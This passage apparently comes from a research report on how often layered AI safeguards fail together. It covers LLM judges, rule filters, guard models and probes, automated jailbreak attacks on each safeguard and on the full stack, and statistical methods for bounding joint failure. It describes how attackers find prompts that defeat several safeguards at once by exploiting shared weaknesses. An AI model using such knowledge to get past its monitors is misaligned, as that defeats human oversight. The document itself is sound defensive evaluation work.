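GPT-5.5 returned a review verdict on 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, while the other judges did so on 2 to 17 and the rules on 3. GPT-5.5 misses 1.4% of dangerous actions if a review verdict counts as a catch, which makes it by far the best judge, but 9.8% if it counts as a miss, which is similar to Haiku and Opus.

Whether escalations count as catches also changes how much GPT-5.5 adds to the three Claude judges. When they do, the Claude judges jointly miss 26 actions and GPT-5.5 catches 21 of those, but eight of the 21 are escalations, so without a human to deal with them it catches 13. The median φ between judges rises from 0.34 to 0.43 when escalations count as misses, while the median for the rule pairs rises only from 0.002 to 0.014.

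Yang's stack had no human reviewer, so the experiment cannot show which way of counting is right. An escalation prevents harm only if the reviewer then stops the action. In a real deployment the reviewer is another layer that can fail, and its failure rate should be measured on the cases the judges escalate.

### Do the rules stay close to independence elsewhere?

Nobody adapted the actions in Yang's tests to get past the checks, so the 1.3% joint failure rate gives no upper bound against an attacker who does.

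All three collections also came from the project that produced the rules, which had used one of them to tune the rules. As an outside check, Yang ran the rules and the three Claude judges on 558 risky code snippets from RedCode, a collection by another team. With review verdicts counted as misses, every layer missed most of the snippets. The rules missed 431, and the judges missed between 336 and 407 each. On the scale of multiplication-equivalent layers, where nested failure is 0 and independence is 1, the rules paired with a judge scored between 0.43 and 0.49, and two judges paired together scored between 0.11 and 0.19. The rules still had less in common with the judges than the judges had with each other, but the rules' failures and the judges' failures were clearly positively dependent. Much of that dependence disappeared once Yang compared snippets of similar difficulty.

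The pattern held when the model versions changed. Yang collected the verdicts again with every version fixed, and the Sonnet judge, now an older model, missed 21 dangerous actions instead of 95. With review verdicts counted as misses, φ was still between 0.34 and 0.58 for the judge pairs and between −0.05 and +0.04 for the rule pairs. The separate failure rates therefore changed much more than the dependence did.

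Yang also tried to prove that the rules and the judges fail independently, which takes more than finding no significant correlation. The main test was whether the odds ratio, which is 1 under independence, lay between one half and two. No rule pair passed. An easier test was whether φ lay between −0.3 and +0.3. All four rule pairs passed, but so did the pair of GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, whose failures are plainly dependent, so Yang discarded the test.

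### Three ways to count joint failure under attack

With an attacker who adapts, it is less clear what a joint failure is. The attacker may need one prompt to get past one safeguard and a different prompt to get past another. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, separate three quantities:

- Behaviour-level co-vulnerability concerns harmful requests. Two safeguards are both vulnerable on a request if the attacker can get it past each of them, possibly in different wordings.
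- Prompt-level co-failure concerns exact wordings. Two safeguards fail together if both miss the same prompt.
- The assembled-stack residual is the share of harmful requests on which the attacker succeeds against the complete stack.

Only prompt-level co-failure is the J in the Fréchet bounds, because only prompt-level tests give both safeguards the same input. Behaviour-level results can be very different. Suppose every request has one wording that gets past safeguard A and another that gets past safeguard B. Both safeguards are then vulnerable on every request, even though no single wording may get past both.

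The experiment used 100 harmful requests and two small open-weight chat models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and the more cautious Llama-2-7B. Seven safeguards protected them:

- a guard model, which is a separate language model that classifies prompts and answers
- two filters that look for statistical oddities in the text
- two probes that read the chat model's internal activity, one at an early layer and one at a middle layer
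- a system prompt that encourages the model to refuse
- an aggregator that runs the model on several altered copies of a prompt and takes a vote

An automated attacker targeted each safeguard separately in three independent runs. On Vicuna, it succeeded on 74% of requests with no safeguard, 65% to 75% with any safeguard other than the guard model, and 3% with the guard model.

### Why a correlation of 0.6 needed a baseline

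At the behaviour level, φ between the six weaker safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. These values are weaker evidence of shared blind spots than they appear, because the attacker found some requests easier than others even without a safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore compared repeated runs against Vicuna with no safeguard. Those runs succeeded on largely the same requests, with an average φ of 0.62.

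Five of the fifteen pairs of weaker safeguards exceeded the baseline of 0.62, by at most 0.026. The three comparisons behind that baseline ranged from 0.56 to 0.66, so the experiment couldn't distinguish any pair from no safeguards at all. The failures are still not independent, because the baseline is far from zero. Joint failure is just as frequent whether the cause lies in the safeguards or in the requests.

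Difficulty explains much of the dependence, as expected from Eckhardt and Lee's models. After Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model, the average φ among the weaker safeguards fell by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. On Llama-2, the same adjustment removed only 34%. Yang estimates that difficulty accounts for 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint failure, depending on how difficulty and review verdicts are scored. An evaluator therefore has no single figure to apply to another stack.

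The guard model's φ with the other safeguards was between 0.01 and 0.11, but these low values are not evidence that it fails independently of them. When one safeguard fails on 3% of attempts, as the guard model did, and another fails on about 72%, φ cannot exceed roughly 0.11. The guard model's φ with one of the text filters was 0.110, so their failures were nested or very nearly nested. The evidence is thin because the guard model failed on only nine of 300 attempts.

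When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran all seven safeguards on the same 800 prompts, taken from one round of attacks, the weaker safeguards looked even worse. The early-layer probe and one of the text filters blocked none of the prompts. Because neither changed the model's answers, their φ with each other was exactly 1, and their joint failure rate equalled the upper Fréchet bound of 73.5%. The other text filter blocked seven prompts, the middle-layer probe 30, and the guard model 786.

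### Attacking the complete stack

A developer who has tested each safeguard separately might estimate the stack's failure rate by counting the requests on which all of them failed. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this estimate with the result of attacking the assembled stack. The table gives their results for Vicuna, along with the product of the separate failure rates.

| Stack | Product of separate rates | All members failed in separate tests | Assembled stack failed | Best member alone |
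|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two text filters | 53% | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Two probes | 55% | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal prompt | 55% | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| One text filter and aggregator | 48% | 59% | 66% | 65% |
| All six without the guard model | 14% | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| All seven | 0.4% | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

In every row, the assembled stack failed more often than expected from the separate tests. The difference is statistically significant in every row but the last, where failures were too rare to tell. None of the four pairs did better than its better member. The six-layer stack did better than its best layer, but by seven percentage points instead of the seventeen expected from the separate tests.

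All four pairs failed slightly more often than their better member alone. The two text filters together failed 72.3% of the time, against 72.0% for the better one. Under the upper Fréchet bound, a pair cannot fail more often than its better member if all the rates are for the same inputs, but here the attacker chose new prompts for each stack. The excess is also small enough to be chance.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between separate and assembled tests to safeguards that interact. The refusal prompt and the aggregator both change what the chat model sees, for instance, and so can change what a probe reads. Random variation between attack runs may explain much of it too. Suppose we apply the separate-test method to two safeguards that do nothing. Each run succeeds on 74% of requests, and with a φ of 0.62 both runs succeed on

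0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.67.

The method would therefore show a reduction from 74% to 67% for two useless safeguards, and the gaps for the four pairs are also about seven points.

The error was in the same direction for Llama-2. When the six safeguards other than the guard model were tested separately, all six failed on the same 1.3% of requests. Combined in a stack, they failed on 6.3%, more than the 5.3% for the best of them alone.

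False refusals also became more common when the safeguards were combined. When the seven safeguards were tested separately on Vicuna, at least one led to a refusal on 60% of 100 harmless prompts. Independent refusals would have given 81%, so the refusals were positively dependent, which lowers the overall error rate when one refusal is enough to cause an error. But the combined stack refused 83% of the prompts, including 23 that every safeguard had let through on its own. Assuming positive dependence, the separate refusal rates would have given an upper bound of 81%, which was too low because combining the safeguards changed how they behaved.

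These results come from small, old models and a single collection of requests, and the labels are noisy. The language model that graded the answers changed its verdict on about 5% of repeated gradings. A human annotator labelled 618 of the answers, mostly the hardest ones, and using those labels did not change the comparison with the baseline. Changing the attack method made more difference, with another method raising the guard model's failure rate from 3% to 19% even though the attacker tried only a thirtieth as many prompts. No pair of the weaker safeguards was clearly above the baseline under that method either.

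### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Research on correlated errors covers far more models than the two safeguard studies, although most of it uses exam-style questions. The setup most similar to a safeguard stack is a panel of judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families judge 1,000 items, for example on whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had labelled each item, and the majority label counted as correct.

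The average φ between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1%. The product of their error rates is about 0.004%, and the upper Fréchet bound is 28.2%, the error rate of the best model. Applying Yang's measure to these figures gives about 2.6 multiplication-equivalent layers out of nine.

Kohli arrives at a similar number, 2.2, with a formula suited to majority voting. The effective number of independent votes among k judges is k/(1 + (k − 1)φ̄), where φ̄ is the average φ over all pairs. With an average of 0.39, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. The formula depends only on pairwise correlations, which do not determine how often all the layers fail, as the earlier examples with three layers showed. It is therefore unsuitable for estimating joint failure.

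Difficulty accounted for little of the dependence in this study. When Kohli shuffled the errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar extent, the average φ was only 0.06. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute much more, 71%, to difficulty, but they measured how hard each request was for the attacked model itself. Disagreement among people may miss that kind of difficulty, because an item can be easy for people and hard for nearly every language model.

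A panel for labelling products in online shops gave nearly the same result. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.36 among 21 judge configurations, with 0.53 for pairs from the same model family and 0.34 for pairs from different families. Using different families lowered the correlation, but most of it remained.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. Among 349 models tested on about 12,000 questions, the rate was 42%, against 13% for random guessing. Among 71 models tested on about 14,000 questions, it was 60%, against 33%. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

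These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer, among the questions both got wrong. They are not joint failure rates, because a stack of two safeguards fails whenever both miss, for any reason. The matches suggest that the models' errors have common causes, since unrelated mistakes would rarely match at such high rates. Some matches may only reflect mistakes in the answer key, which cause every well-informed model to be marked wrong for the same answer.

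A measure from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, is closer to φ. It compares how often two models agree with how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. For answers that are simply right or wrong, it reduces to

κ = 2(J − p₁p₂) / (p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂),

which always has the same sign as φ and equals it when the two failure rates are the same. Across more than 100 open-weight models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Kim and colleagues found the same tendency after allowing for shared companies and architectures. If it also holds for safeguards, replacing two classifiers with better ones would reduce both failure rates, but joint failure would fall by less than the product suggests.

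Goel and colleagues also found that language models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the analysis controlled for accuracy. A judge used as a safeguard to check another model's work is less likely to notice a mistake it would have made itself.

More recent studies have similar results, though they vary in how directly they apply to safeguards. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, among cases where at least one is wrong. Like Kim and colleagues' measure, it does not count different wrong answers as a joint failure, although two safeguards that err in different ways still fail jointly. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations between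 0.74 and 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

Correlated errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model and still leave a low joint failure rate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4%, so all of them failed on only 1.6%, below the upper bound of 9.5% set by the best model's error rate. A stack of safeguards can stop a harmful request if just one layer flags it, but that layer has to be able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or the stack will also raise many false alarms.

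### Has any study found negative dependence?

In these measurements, the errors of language models used as judges were almost always positively dependent. This was true of all six of Yang's pairs and all 36 of Kohli's, where the lowest φ was 0.16. Alotaibi and Ahmed's 21 pairs of safeguards also had positive behaviour-level correlations on Vicuna. The only negative value, −0.05, appeared after they adjusted for difficulty, and was between the guard model and a text filter that blocked almost nothing.

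The best candidates for negative dependence are two of Yang's rule pairs. The rules and Opus both missed seven actions, compared with 7.9 expected under independence, and the rules and Sonnet both missed ten, compared with 12.7. Neither shortfall is statistically significant. On the 129 dangerous actions in the collection that the project used to tune the rules, no action got past both the rules and a judge, but fewer than one joint miss per pair would be expected under independence. In the other two collections, most of the rule pairs had a positive φ, and on RedCode the rule pairs were clearly positively dependent.

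On the fixed cases that Yang used, text-matching rules paired with a language-model judge therefore come closest to independence. The samples are too small to show whether their φ is slightly above or slightly below zero, and no study here has found a pair of safeguards whose joint failure rate is reliably below the product of their individual failure rates.

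## Why is negative dependence hard to establish?

To prove negative dependence, an evaluator has to show that joint failures are rarer than the product of the separate failure rates, which is already small for good safeguards. Suppose testers run both classifiers in the running example on a random sample of n harmful requests, and nothing gets past both. If the true joint failure rate is J, the chance of this result is (1 − J)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the testers can rule out every J that makes this chance smaller than 5%, which leaves an upper limit of

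1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Showing that joint failure is below 0.1%, the independence product, therefore takes about 3,000 harmful requests without a single joint miss. The number grows quickly as safeguards improve or developers add layers:

| Separate failure rates | Independence product | Harmful cases needed, with no joint miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | 1% | 300 |
| 5% and 2% | 0.1% | 3,000 |
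| 5%, 2% and 10% | 0.01% | 30,000 |
| 0.1% and 0.1% | one in a million | 3 million |
| Ten layers at 10% each | one in ten billion | 30 billion |

Most of these cases carry no information about dependence. The output classifier misses about 60 of the 3,000 harmful requests, and the whole proof depends on those 60 because only they could become joint misses. If the two classifiers were independent, the input classifier would miss 5% of those on average, or three. The chance that it would miss none is 0.95⁶⁰, which is just under 5%.

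The sample sizes in the table are also minimums, because they assume that no joint miss turns up. When the two classifiers had opposite weaknesses on stories and encoded text, their joint failure rate was 0.055%. At that rate, a sample of 3,000 requests contains at least one joint miss about four times in five, and a single one pushes the upper limit back above 0.1%. Testers would need about 25,000 requests for an 80% chance of showing that the dependence is negative. If the misses are exactly independent, J is on the boundary between positive and negative dependence, and the test finds negative dependence only one time in twenty, however large the sample.

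Butler and Finelli (1993) made this argument about independence in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They had in mind systems such as aircraft controls, where the acceptable probability of failure is between one in ten million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. Suppose three separately written programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the system fails when any two of them fail together. If the programs fail independently, a given pair fails together about once in ten billion hours. If joint failures actually happen once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would most likely show none, and engineers who took that as evidence of independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of about 300.

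Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments can refute independence, as Knight and Leveson's did, but only for programs that fail together often enough to be observed. Experiments cannot confirm independence for programs as reliable as an aircraft needs. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise finds that science supports only fairly modest claims about software reliability. Negative dependence is a weaker claim than independence, but establishing either requires ruling out an excess of joint failures, which is the difficult part.

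The argument is weaker for AI safeguards that fail as often as those in the running example, because three thousand harmful requests make an ordinary test set. Testers can also run a classifier much faster than real traffic arrives, which makes a large difference in Butler and Finelli's calculations. If each test lasts a tenth of a second, they calculate that testing would take over a million years for a flight program that takes ten inputs a second, but only 1.3 years for a program that takes one input a day.

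Computing time is therefore unlikely to stop anyone from running three million tests on a classifier. Finding three million different harmful requests that represent the stated distribution is much harder. Rewording a thousand requests three thousand times each would produce enough text, but a classifier that misses one version of a request will often miss the others, so the sample provides far less information than three million independently drawn requests would.

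### Data that prove the sign already bound joint failure

Three thousand tests without a joint miss show that joint failure is below 0.1%. The evaluator wanted to establish negative dependence to get that bound, but the tests give it without any claim about dependence. In general, when the separate failure rates are known, negative dependence and the bound are the same inequality, so any data that prove one also prove the other.

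A smaller test can lower the upper bound on joint failure without showing whether dependence is negative or positive. Of 560 dangerous actions, seven got past both Yang's text-matching rules and Opus judge. The exact 95% interval for their joint failure rate runs from about 0.5% to 2.6%. It contains the product of their individual failure rates, 1.4%, so their dependence could be negative, zero or positive. The paired results still lower the upper bound from the Fréchet bound of 10.5% to 2.6%, provided that new actions resemble those in the test.

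The sign of the dependence is just as uncertain for the other pairs that include the rules. Yang gives 90% intervals for their odds ratios, where a value below 1 means negative dependence. The interval is 0.37 to 1.79 for the rules and Opus and 0.36 to 1.35 for the rules and Sonnet, and the widest of the four is 0.31 to 10.02. For three of the four pairs, 560 actions were too few to place the odds ratio between one half and two even if it had been exactly 1. If the rules and Opus fail together at the observed rate of 1.25%, proving that this rate is below the product of their individual failure rates would take tens of thousands of dangerous actions.

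Even the collection in which no dangerous action got past both the rules and a judge is weak evidence of negative dependence. It contained only 129 dangerous actions, so the upper limit on the joint failure rate is still 2.3% (3/129, by the rule of three).

Knowing the sign of the dependence would be useful if it carried over to situations without paired data. A developer who had once proved that two classifiers' misses are negatively dependent could then remeasure each classifier's miss rate after each change and multiply the two to get an upper bound on the joint miss rate. But the dependence would have to stay negative as the requests and classifiers changed.

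### A small group of requests can reverse the sign

A negative sign, like a positive one, holds only for a given mix of requests, and a small change in the mix can reverse it. Suppose the two classifiers with opposite weaknesses also receive a third kind of request, such as requests in a language that neither saw in training. These make up only 1% of harmful requests, and each classifier independently misses half of them.

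| | Stories | Encoded text | Unfamiliar language | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 100% |
| Input classifier misses | 8% | 2% | 50% | 5.45% |
| Output classifier misses | 0.5% | 3.5% | 50% | 2.48% |
| **Both miss** | 0.04% | 0.07% | 25% | **0.30%** |

The product of the overall failure rates is now about 0.14%, and joint failure is about 0.30%, so the dependence has become positive. Over 80% of the joint misses come from the third kind of request, which makes up 1% of the total. A share of about 0.2% would be enough to reverse the sign.

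Results from Alotaibi and Ahmed show how strongly the sign can depend on the mix for real detectors. They measured how often two of their safeguards, a text filter and the middle-layer probe, blocked three kinds of prompt aimed at Vicuna:

| | Plain harmful prompts | Prompts with a fixed attack suffix | Fluent prompts from an automated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text filter blocks | 0% | 100% | 0% |
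| Middle-layer probe blocks | 89% | 22% | 0% |

On a mix of half plain prompts and half suffix prompts, the filter would miss 50% and the probe 44.5%. Both would miss only 5.5%, because the filter stops every suffix prompt and the probe stops most of the plain ones. The product is about 22%, so the misses are strongly negatively dependent, with a φ of about −0.67. Fluent prompts get past both detectors. Once they make up more than about 60% of the mix, with the rest still split evenly, the sign turns positive. Nobody ran the detectors on these mixes, but the filter blocks either all or none of each kind, so the separate rates determine the joint ones. (A miss here means only that the detector let the prompt through. The chat model itself refused most of the plain prompts.)

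Negative dependence on one mix of requests shows that requests which defeat both safeguards are scarce in that mix, but not that they are scarce among the requests an attacker could write. An attacker gains nothing from a request that only one safeguard misses, so an attacker who can try many requests will keep only those that defeat both. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite earlier work on combined classifiers in which an attacker who exploits a property the classifiers share defeats all of them with the effort of defeating one.

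In the three-class example, an attacker who sends only requests in the unfamiliar language gets 25% of them past both classifiers. The classifiers' misses are independent on this traffic, so the joint failure rate still does not exceed the product of their individual miss rates, but that product is now also 25%.

### Rare failures, wrong labels and changing models

For a fixed mix of requests, the correlation between safeguards becomes harder to estimate as the safeguards improve. If a safeguard never fails, φ is undefined because its formula divides by zero. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose Vicuna as their main model partly because attacks on it succeed often enough to give a usable correlation.

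On Llama-2, the unprotected model complied with only about 15 of 100 requests. The correlation between two runs of the same attack was 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17 for the three pairs of runs. After two runs, no pair of safeguards appeared to exceed the baseline. The third run lowered the baseline enough that eight pairs exceeded it, though none by more than the variation between runs. Butler and Finelli found the same limit with software. Experiments yield data about dependence only when joint failures are fairly common, but the answer is needed most for systems where they are rare.

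Wrong labels can matter more than small samples. Suppose that 0.1% of the requests labeled harmful in a test set are harmless, and that both classifiers correctly let them through. The testers count these as joint misses. For the pair with opposite weaknesses, this raises the measured joint failure rate from 0.055% to about 0.155%, while the product of the two individual failure rates rises only from 0.1% to about 0.107%. The joint rate now exceeds the product, so negative dependence looks positive.

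A grader can also hide joint misses by overlooking harm in the answers that got through. The human annotator for Alotaibi and Ahmed labelled 618 answers and found harm in 494, while the automated graders found it in 402. Most of these answers were hard cases, so the error rate over all answers is probably lower. But the main grader's 5% rate of changed verdicts is fifty times the joint failure rate in the running example.

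Verdicts also depend on how testers present the cases. When Yang's judges saw actions one at a time instead of in batches of ten, about a tenth of their verdicts changed. According to the records, Opus 4.8 missed 48 of the 560 dangerous actions in one set of verdicts and 72 in another.

Testers may also measure a different model from the one they requested. Yang requested Opus 5, but the provider answered 50 of the 112 batches with Opus 4.8. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the switch was the model name in the log. φ was +0.047 between the rules and Opus 5, and −0.069 between the rules and Opus 4.8. Neither value is clearly different from zero, and the two versions judged different mixes of actions, so these results do not show that the update changed the dependence. But the small negative value for the whole sample combines results from both models, so an evaluator cannot attribute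 it to either one.

An update that improves a safeguard can change the dependence from negative to positive. Suppose the input classifier's failure rate falls from 5% to 2.5%, but the output classifier already caught every request it newly catches. The two classifiers with opposite weaknesses still jointly miss 0.055%, but the product of their failure rates falls from 0.1% to 0.05%, so their misses are now positively dependent. Yang saw a similar change after adding the pack of cloud rules. In the collection that covered cloud systems, the rules' φ with every judge rose, in one case from −0.01 to +0.08, while the number of joint misses stayed the same. A developer who kept assuming negative dependence would have lowered the claimed upper bound after every such improvement, even though joint failure had not changed.

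### Dependence that appears only at the extremes

Developers have much more data on classifiers' scores than on their joint misses, because every request produces a score. But the way the scores move together may not establish the sign of the dependence between misses. De Vecchi, Nendel and Vanduffel (2026) prove in *Hidden Dependence and Aggregate Tail Risk* that even near-complete knowledge of a joint distribution can leave the worst case unchanged.

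They study losses whose separate distributions are known. An analyst also has a model of how the losses move together and knows that the true joint distribution is close to that model. However close it is, beyond some level of rarity the worst case is as bad as it would be if the analyst knew nothing about the dependence. This happens because the model may be right except in a rare event in which all the losses take their largest values at once, a possibility they call hidden dependence. If the event is rare enough, it changes the whole distribution too little to conflict with what the analyst knows. The theorem covers any total that never falls when one of the losses rises, and any risk measure that depends only on the worst outcomes. It also holds when the analyst knows a correlation coefficient to within any margin, however narrow.

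Classifier scores can behave in the same way. Suppose two classifiers score requests for how harmless they look, and each misses the top-scoring 0.1% of harmful ones. If both give their top scores to the same requests, the failures are nested and joint failure is 0.1%, a thousand times the product of their failure rates. Spearman's rank correlation compares how the classifiers rank requests. If the remaining scores are independent, it is only 0.003 by a formula from De Vecchi and colleagues. If the remaining scores instead have a rank correlation of −0.2, the overall correlation is −0.196. The second classifier still catches nothing the first misses, even though their scores are negatively correlated.

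The theorem shows which kinds of dependence are consistent with the evidence, but not how probable they are. De Vecchi and colleagues acknowledge the objection that such extreme dependence may be unrealistic. They reply that analysts without enough data on extreme events should leave a wide range of possibilities open, and that financial risks have been observed to move together in extreme conditions. An attack technique that makes any request look harmless would likewise raise both classifiers' scores at once.

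Data on misses are more informative than data on scores. An upper limit on φ at the cut-offs in use lowers the bound on joint failure, but it does not rule out a hidden event. In an example with yes/no variables, De Vecchi and colleagues calculate how large this event can be. If two classifiers each miss 1% of requests and φ is at most 0.1, their misses could be independent on all but about one request in a thousand, and both could be certain to miss that one. The joint failure rate would then be about 0.11%, eleven times the product of their miss rates.

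Counting joint misses also takes fewer requests than studying the scores. Testers would need more than 400,000 requests to tell a rank correlation of 0.003 from zero, but a sample of 3,000 would contain, on average, three of the joint misses that cause it.

### Can the design of the safeguards settle the sign?

Engineers often accept claims about dependence that they have not tested. Butler and Finelli consider it reasonable to assume that redundant hardware fails independently if the parts have separate housings and power supplies, electrical isolation and shielding, although they say nobody can prove or test this. The physics of wear and interference supports the assumption. Butler and Finelli found the corresponding arguments for software too weak, because programming errors come from human reasoning and no known law describes how two people's errors are related.

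A structural argument for negative dependence is usually based on a division of labour, in which each classifier is strong where the other is weak. Alotaibi and Ahmed mention one published design in which different defenders specialise in different classes of attack.

To show that one classifier is weak on stories and the other on encoded text, testers need only measure each classifier's failure rate on each kind of request. These rates are much higher than the joint failure rate, so testers can measure them to the same relative precision with a far smaller sample. But inferring negative dependence from these rates requires two further assumptions.

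The first is that the misses are close to independent within each kind of request. For the classifiers with opposite weaknesses, a φ of only 0.02 within stories and within encoded text would raise joint failure from 0.055% to 0.1%, the product of their miss rates, and cancel the negative dependence. Variation in difficulty among stories could easily produce a correlation that large.

The argument also assumes that hardly any requests fall outside both specialities. If both classifiers always miss a certain kind of request, their dependence becomes positive once that kind makes up about 0.05% of the total. To rule out a gap of that size, testers need about 6,000 harmful requests without a joint miss, twice as many as they need to bound joint failure at 0.1% directly. The argument can therefore replace a large sample only if something other than testing shows that the specialities cover everything.

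Intuitions about which requests defeat both safeguards are unreliable. Yang expected that disguised commands, such as encoded ones, might get past two language-model judges at once. After allowing for difficulty, 11 of 12 comparisons pointed the other way, including the only two that were statistically significant. Few disguised commands got past both judges, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Knowing that two safeguards look different doesn't help much either. Alotaibi and Ahmed included a text filter that uses no language model, reasoning that if different mechanisms were enough, it should be the most diverse member of the stack. It blocked almost nothing, so it added no catches of its own.

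The argument is strongest when a safeguard's design guarantees its speciality. Suppose half of the dangerous actions an AI agent might take would change a company's main database, and the agent has no permission to change it. If the permission system works correctly, it stops all of those actions, however an attacker words them. Suppose it misses 10% of the other dangerous actions, while a language-model judge misses 8% of the database actions and 2% of the others. Each safeguard then has an overall failure rate of 5%. If their misses on the other actions are independent, both safeguards miss 0.1% of all dangerous actions, whereas multiplying their overall failure rates gives 0.25%.

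An attacker who tries only non-database actions gets 0.2% of them past both safeguards, still below 0.25%. With the guarantee, we don't have to assume anything about how the permission system performs on database actions. The guarantee holds however an action is worded, but it doesn't cover non-database actions. If the permission system misses all the non-database actions that the judge misses, the joint failure rate is 1% on the original mix and 2% for the attacker who avoids the database.

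## What other evidence lowers the upper bound?

An evaluator who knows only the sign of the dependence can lower the upper bound on joint failure only if that sign is negative. Numerical evidence can lower the bound even when the failures are clearly positively dependent. In the running example, the output classifier misses 200 of 10,000 harmful requests. If the input classifier is sure to catch at least 100 of those 200, joint failure is at most 1%, whatever the sign of the dependence.

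### Capping the correlation

Suppose an evaluator can show that φ is no greater than some value c. The identity that gives J from φ then becomes an upper bound:

J ≤ p₁p₂ + c√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

With c = 0.2, at most about 0.71% of harmful requests get past both classifiers. The cap c lowers the upper bound only if it is below 0.62, the value of φ at nested failure.

For two safeguards that each miss one request in a thousand, the same cap lowers the bound from 0.1% to about 0.02%.

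The cap must apply to φ, because the same value of another correlation measure can imply a different joint probability. Ferson and colleagues compare φ with the Frank model, in which a correlation of −1 or +1 is possible at any pair of failure rates. For events with probabilities 0.29 and 0.22, a correlation of 0.2 gives a joint probability of 0.101 if it is φ and 0.0695 if it is the Frank correlation. The relative gap is wider for rare failures. In the running example, a Frank correlation of 0.2 gives a joint probability of about 0.12%, a sixth of the figure for φ.

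An evaluator with enough paired results to cap φ could use them to bound joint failure directly. A cap is therefore most useful if it carries over from one version of the safeguards to the next. Yang's experiments give some evidence that it can, since φ between language-model judges stayed between 0.34 and 0.58 after one judge's misses fell from 95 to 21. But a cap of 0.6 would lower the upper bound in the running example only from 2% to 1.93%. The text-matching rules had a much lower φ with the judges, which would allow a much tighter cap, but their failures became clearly dependent on the judges' failures when both were tested on the outside collection of code snippets.

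### Capping conditional failure

Joint failure equals the input classifier's miss rate multiplied by the output classifier's miss rate on the requests that get past it. If the second figure is at most 20%, then

J ≤ 5% × 20% = 1%.

If failures were nested, the output classifier would miss 40% of what the input classifier misses, so any cap on that share below 40% lowers the upper bound. The same percentage cap in the other direction lowers the bound further. If the input classifier misses at most 20% of what the output classifier misses, joint failure is at most 2% × 20% = 0.4%.

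To establish such a cap, testers need to run one classifier on a random sample of the other's misses. Suppose they collect 50 harmful requests that got past the input classifier, and the output classifier misses four of them. The 95% upper limit on the output classifier's conditional miss rate is then about 17%, which puts joint failure at no more than about 0.9%. The testers don't have to run the output classifier on the requests that the input classifier stopped, but they do need some source other than the two classifiers to confirm that the 50 requests are harmful.

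Live monitoring often lacks such a source. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a system in which small classifiers screen an AI agent's activity by examining patterns inside the model, and a language-model reviewer checks what they flag. OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity that the classifiers don't flag for further review. This sample can show how often the reviewer catches something the classifiers missed, but not what both missed, unless somebody else examines the same activity.

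Capture–recapture, a method biologists use to count animals, can estimate how many cases both safeguards missed. The estimate is the number of cases that only the first safeguard missed times the number that only the second missed, divided by the number that both caught. With independent failures in the running example, this gives 490 × 190 / 9,310 = 10 joint misses, which is the true number. With nested failures it gives 300 × 0 / 9,500 = 0, but the true number is 200. Positive dependence makes the estimate too low, so the estimate alone cannot supply an upper bound.

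### Borrowing numbers from nuclear engineering

Engineers who have no paired data for a new plant often use a conditional failure rate from experience elsewhere. They need this rate mainly because of common-cause failure, in which one event disables several components. Ferson and colleagues list shared causes such as fire, flooding, vibration and contamination, which they say can account for more of a system's risk than random hardware faults.

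The beta factor, which Karl Fleming introduced in the 1970s, is the share β of a component's failures that come from a cause that also disables its twin. For two identical components that each fail with probability p, and whose other failures are independent,

J = βp + (1 − β)²p².

When failures are rare, the first term dominates. With p = 0.1% and β = 10%, joint failure is about 0.01%, a hundred times what it would be under independence. In the running example, if a tenth of the output classifier's misses have a cause that always makes the input classifier miss too, and all the other misses are independent, joint failure is about 0.29%.

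Analysts estimate β from records of past equipment failures, and 10% is a common generic value for it. The functional-safety standard IEC 61508 instead has a checklist that scores a design on factors such as physical separation, diversity and maintenance. The score determines a β between 0.5% and 10%, depending partly on the type of equipment.

Those values do not transfer to language models. For Yang's Haiku and Opus judges, which shared about half of their misses, solving the formula for β gives about 46%. The formula also assumes that failures with no shared cause are independent. If an evaluator knows only that 10% of the misses have an identified shared cause, the other 90% could still overlap completely, so the upper bound does not change.

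Human-reliability analysts use a similar device for two people, or one person doing two tasks. In their 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which sets out a method called THERP, Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann define five levels of dependence. If the second task fails with probability N on its own, its failure probability after the first has failed is

N + k(1 − N),

where k is 0 for zero dependence, 1/20 for low, 1/7 for moderate, 1/2 for high and 1 for complete. The result depends on which safeguard comes first:

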